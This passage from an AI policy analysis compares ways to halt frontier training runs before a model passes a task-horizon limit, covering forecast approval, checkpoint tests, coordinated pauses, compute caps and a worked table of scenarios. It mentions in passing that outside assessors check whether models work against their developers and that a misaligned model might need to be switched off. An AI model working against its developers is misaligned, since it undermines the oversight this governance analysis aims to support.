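Exceptions create disputes, because somebody has to decide whether a medical model is also a good programmer. With a horizon test, officials don't need to judge the developer's purpose. A model that reads X-rays would fail METR's software tasks, so the regulator could let the run continue. The developer would lose little time if testers started about two weeks before the run reached its step limit.

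This would not help a model whose true horizon was near the limit, even if the model was safe in every other way. But its developer would have the same complaint about a horizon trigger alone.

### Other ways to stop a run in time

#### Approval by forecast

Governments could require developers to get approval before training by showing that the planned model will probably stay under the limit. The compute formula forecasts a 95-hour horizon for a run with four times the compute of a 40-hour model. If officials accept at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing the 160-hour limit, they would refuse this run, whether they used the compute formula or a forecast from earlier models. Forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2.4, so officials could approve only runs forecast to stay below 38 hours. That is shorter than the existing model's horizon, so no frontier run would qualify, whatever its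 size.

To get the 95-hour forecast approved, the developer would have to show that its forecasts are usually within a factor of about 1.4. The benchmark-based guess for Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly that close, but the forecaster made it after the model was finished. A developer knows more than outsiders about its own algorithms and small-scale experiments, so it may do better. Officials could score its past forecasts and approve larger runs as its record improved.

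The opposite arrangement would require the government to prove danger. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes such a bill, which he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. To halt a training run, the Commerce Secretary would have to convince a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

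Wiblin is a critic of the bill. Amodei's public outline of 30 November looks stricter than the bill, since it would make companies meet safety thresholds before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

A horizon forecast could hardly satisfy a court that demanded proof of imminent danger. If the forecast were exactly at the limit, the model would have only a 50% chance of exceeding it.

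#### Compulsory checkpoint tests alone

Evaluators can test checkpoints without forecasting the whole run or capping its size. Outside access to checkpoints is becoming more common. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that can include access to checkpoints and training data. Apollo plans to keep a team of six inside OpenAI for four months.

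OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily, and thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The assessors are also mainly checking whether models work against their developers, not how long the models' task horizons are. Law could fix both problems. But if a scheme relies only on tests, a run continues while the testers and the developer argue, which gives a company that wants to finish the run a reason to keep arguing.

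#### One crossing halts everyone

Governments could also halt every developer's large runs as soon as any model passes the limit, a compulsory version of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing.

Rivals would often be well below the limit at that point. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best Chinese model would have a horizon of about 46 hours when the leading American model reaches 160 hours.

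This rule would reward the company that crossed the threshold, because its competitors would have to stop while it owned the best model in the world. The agreement would also have to bar that company from using or selling the model.

False alarms would also become more likely as more companies took part. Suppose three developers each have a model with a true horizon of 100 hours, and measurements have a typical error of a factor of two. Each model has about a 25% chance of measuring above 160 hours. If the errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one does so and halts the whole industry. A second measurement before the halt would reduce this risk but take another two weeks.

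IFP, a think tank, suggests a way to make such a halt less expensive. Once automated AI research passed a set threshold, the government would encourage companies to shift their computers and staff to serving customers, building applications, or making the research safer. Companies would then keep earning money from their chips during the halt. A horizon could serve as the threshold.

#### A limit on total research compute

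A limit on the size of training runs would not cover the experiments that, in Whitfill and colleagues' theory, improve the algorithms. If the limit froze run sizes while research compute kept growing at its past rate, the paper's estimates for OpenAI imply that between a third and a half of horizon growth would continue, depending on whether human researchers count as an input.

The compute-only version of the theory predicts that horizon growth would gradually stop if a limit also froze the compute for experiments. The version that includes human researchers predicts that about 13% of the growth would remain if staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. Neither version is reliable for a period of heavy automation, because AI systems that do research could add far more labor than that staff growth would.

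The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out a compute limit as an alternative to third-party safety assessments. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

Officials would struggle to tell safety research from research into better models. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors.

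The proposal would also require companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, because a company could otherwise cheat by asking an outside customer to generate training data and then buying it back. Auditors with extensive access would check how companies used their computers. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with potential whistleblowers might be sufficient.

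Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a simpler cap on the share of compute used to improve capabilities. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities work or other work, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their example, a company that used 64% of its compute for capabilities research would cut that share to about 20%.

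They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year, and say this is probably not enough. The power law suggests why a fixed share would cause only a limited delay. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces compute by a factor of about 4.3. If training runs shrank by the same factor, the next model's horizon would be about half as long, a setback of one doubling, or 3.6 months at the recent pace.

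If the company's total compute grew 4.5-fold a year, 15% of next year's supply would be about the same amount as 64% of this year's. So a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage, or cap the amount of research compute instead.

Checking the totals would also be hard. The longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* says the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. The paper estimates an error of about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21% of its compute for capabilities.

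The AI Futures Project prefers safety assessments to compute caps in principle. Third parties would estimate the risk from each company's planned work, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1% existential risk per month. A constant cap on research compute slows progress mostly while AI is less capable, when extra time is less valuable. An assessment could also make a company switch off one misaligned model, which a compute cap can't do. But assessments are subjective, companies would press the assessors to find low risks, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

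A horizon trigger could fix part of the first problem by tightening the research cap as horizons lengthened. The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting the shares according to measured capabilities, and suggests measuring them with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A measured horizon could be used instead. A mistake would matter less than it would with an outright halt, because the cap would only tighten a little too early or too late.

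Governments could instead limit which models companies may use for research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as, or slightly better than, a deployment lag, which would let companies use only models that are some months old. Ideally they would combine the two, since the cap slows research immediately and the lag has longer-lasting benefits. Neither rule sets a maximum horizon, so an agreement meant to set one would still need tests.

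### Four designs for the same run

The differences are easiest to see on one planned run. The best existing model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the agreement sets a limit of 160 hours, and a developer plans a five-month run with four times the existing model's compute. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The run lasts 150 days and uses compute at a steady rate, so it matches the existing model's compute after about 38 days.
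- The horizon at any point is 40 × (c × a)^γ, where c is the compute used so far relative to the existing model and a is the gain from better algorithms.
- Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, which makes a about 1.7. If they improve twice as fast, a is 2.8. The developer doesn't change them during the run.
- Every test is accurate and takes two weeks while training continues. Officials act on the day of the result.

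When testing happens only at the end, the developer may start because the existing model's 40-hour horizon is below the trigger of about 50 hours for a six-month delay. If officials instead approve runs by forecast, they refuse any run with more than a one-in-twenty chance of passing 160 hours.

Under checkpoint tests alone, testers start on days 38, 56, 84 and 127, each time the compute has grown by half. Officials halt the run unless, assuming γ is 1, the model's horizon would stay within 160 hours until the next result or the end of the run. The highest horizons that pass are 85, 91, 96 and 135 hours, respectively. The fourth design uses the same tests and adds a step limit of twice the existing model's compute. The run reaches that limit on day 75 and stops automatically unless a result has already cleared it to continue.

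If γ is really 0.454, the model finishes training with a horizon of 95 hours, or 120 hours with the faster algorithms, and nobody needs to stop it. Only approval by forecast blocks it. Both designs with checkpoint tests let it finish on time, though with the faster algorithms it passes the third test only narrowly, at 93 hours.

If γ is 1, the run is dangerous. The table includes what happens if there is no usable test result because the developer disputes the tests, denies access or hides a checkpoint.

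| Design | When it stops the run | Longest horizon reached | With algorithms twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only at the end | Never; the result arrives on day 164 | 270 hours | 454 hours |
| Approval by forecast | Before it starts | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Checkpoint tests alone | Day 70, or day 52 with faster algorithms | 126 hours | 156 hours |
| Checkpoint tests alone, with no usable results | Never | 270 hours | 454 hours |
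| Step limit with checkpoint tests | Day 70, or day 52 with faster algorithms | 126 hours | 156 hours |
| Step limit, with no usable results | Day 75 | 135 hours | 227 hours |

If a model is tested only at the end of training, it can reach 1.7 times the limit, or 2.8 times if algorithms improve twice as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which makes the second case realistic. Mowshowitz notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

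Approval by forecast never leads to an overshoot here because officials never approve the run. If the existing horizon were short enough for them to approve a run, faster algorithms would make their estimate of the risk too low without anyone noticing. Using the slope of 0.454, a run approved with an estimated one-in-twenty chance of passing the limit would have a true chance of about one in twelve.

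Checkpoint tests work well even when algorithms improve because the model's answers already reflect the improvement, so officials don't have to estimate a. They would miss an improvement only if the developer introduced better methods during the run and no extra test followed.

The step limit on compute adds nothing when the tests work, but when no usable results arrive, it halves the longest horizon, from 270 hours to 135 or from 454 to 227. The 227-hour horizon is still 1.4 times the horizon limit, because the step limit of twice the compute allowed for slower algorithmic progress. A step limit of 1.4 times the compute would have stopped that run at about 160 hours.

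The table understates the effect of delay. If officials took two weeks to decide after each result, checkpoint tests alone would stop the run at a horizon of about 150 hours, or about 200 hours with the faster algorithms. A step limit would hold the first run to 135 hours. It wouldn't help with the second, because officials would halt that run on day 66, before it reached twice the compute.

Neither design works if the measurements are badly wrong. If every test showed half the true horizon, the run would pass all four tests and reach a horizon of 270 hours by the end, with or without the step limit. With the faster algorithms, officials would halt it on day 98, when its horizon was almost 300 hours. They could guard against this by halving the horizon allowed at each test, but they would then stop the harmless version of the run on day 52. If officials suspect an error, the step limit makes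 it easier to correct, because they can hold the run at the limit while testers repeat the measurement.

A halt also has to last. Suppose officials stopped the dangerous run on day 70, at 126 hours, under an order that expired after 45 days, as in the bill Wiblin describes. If they couldn't renew the order, the developer could resume training, and within 19 days the model would pass 160 hours.
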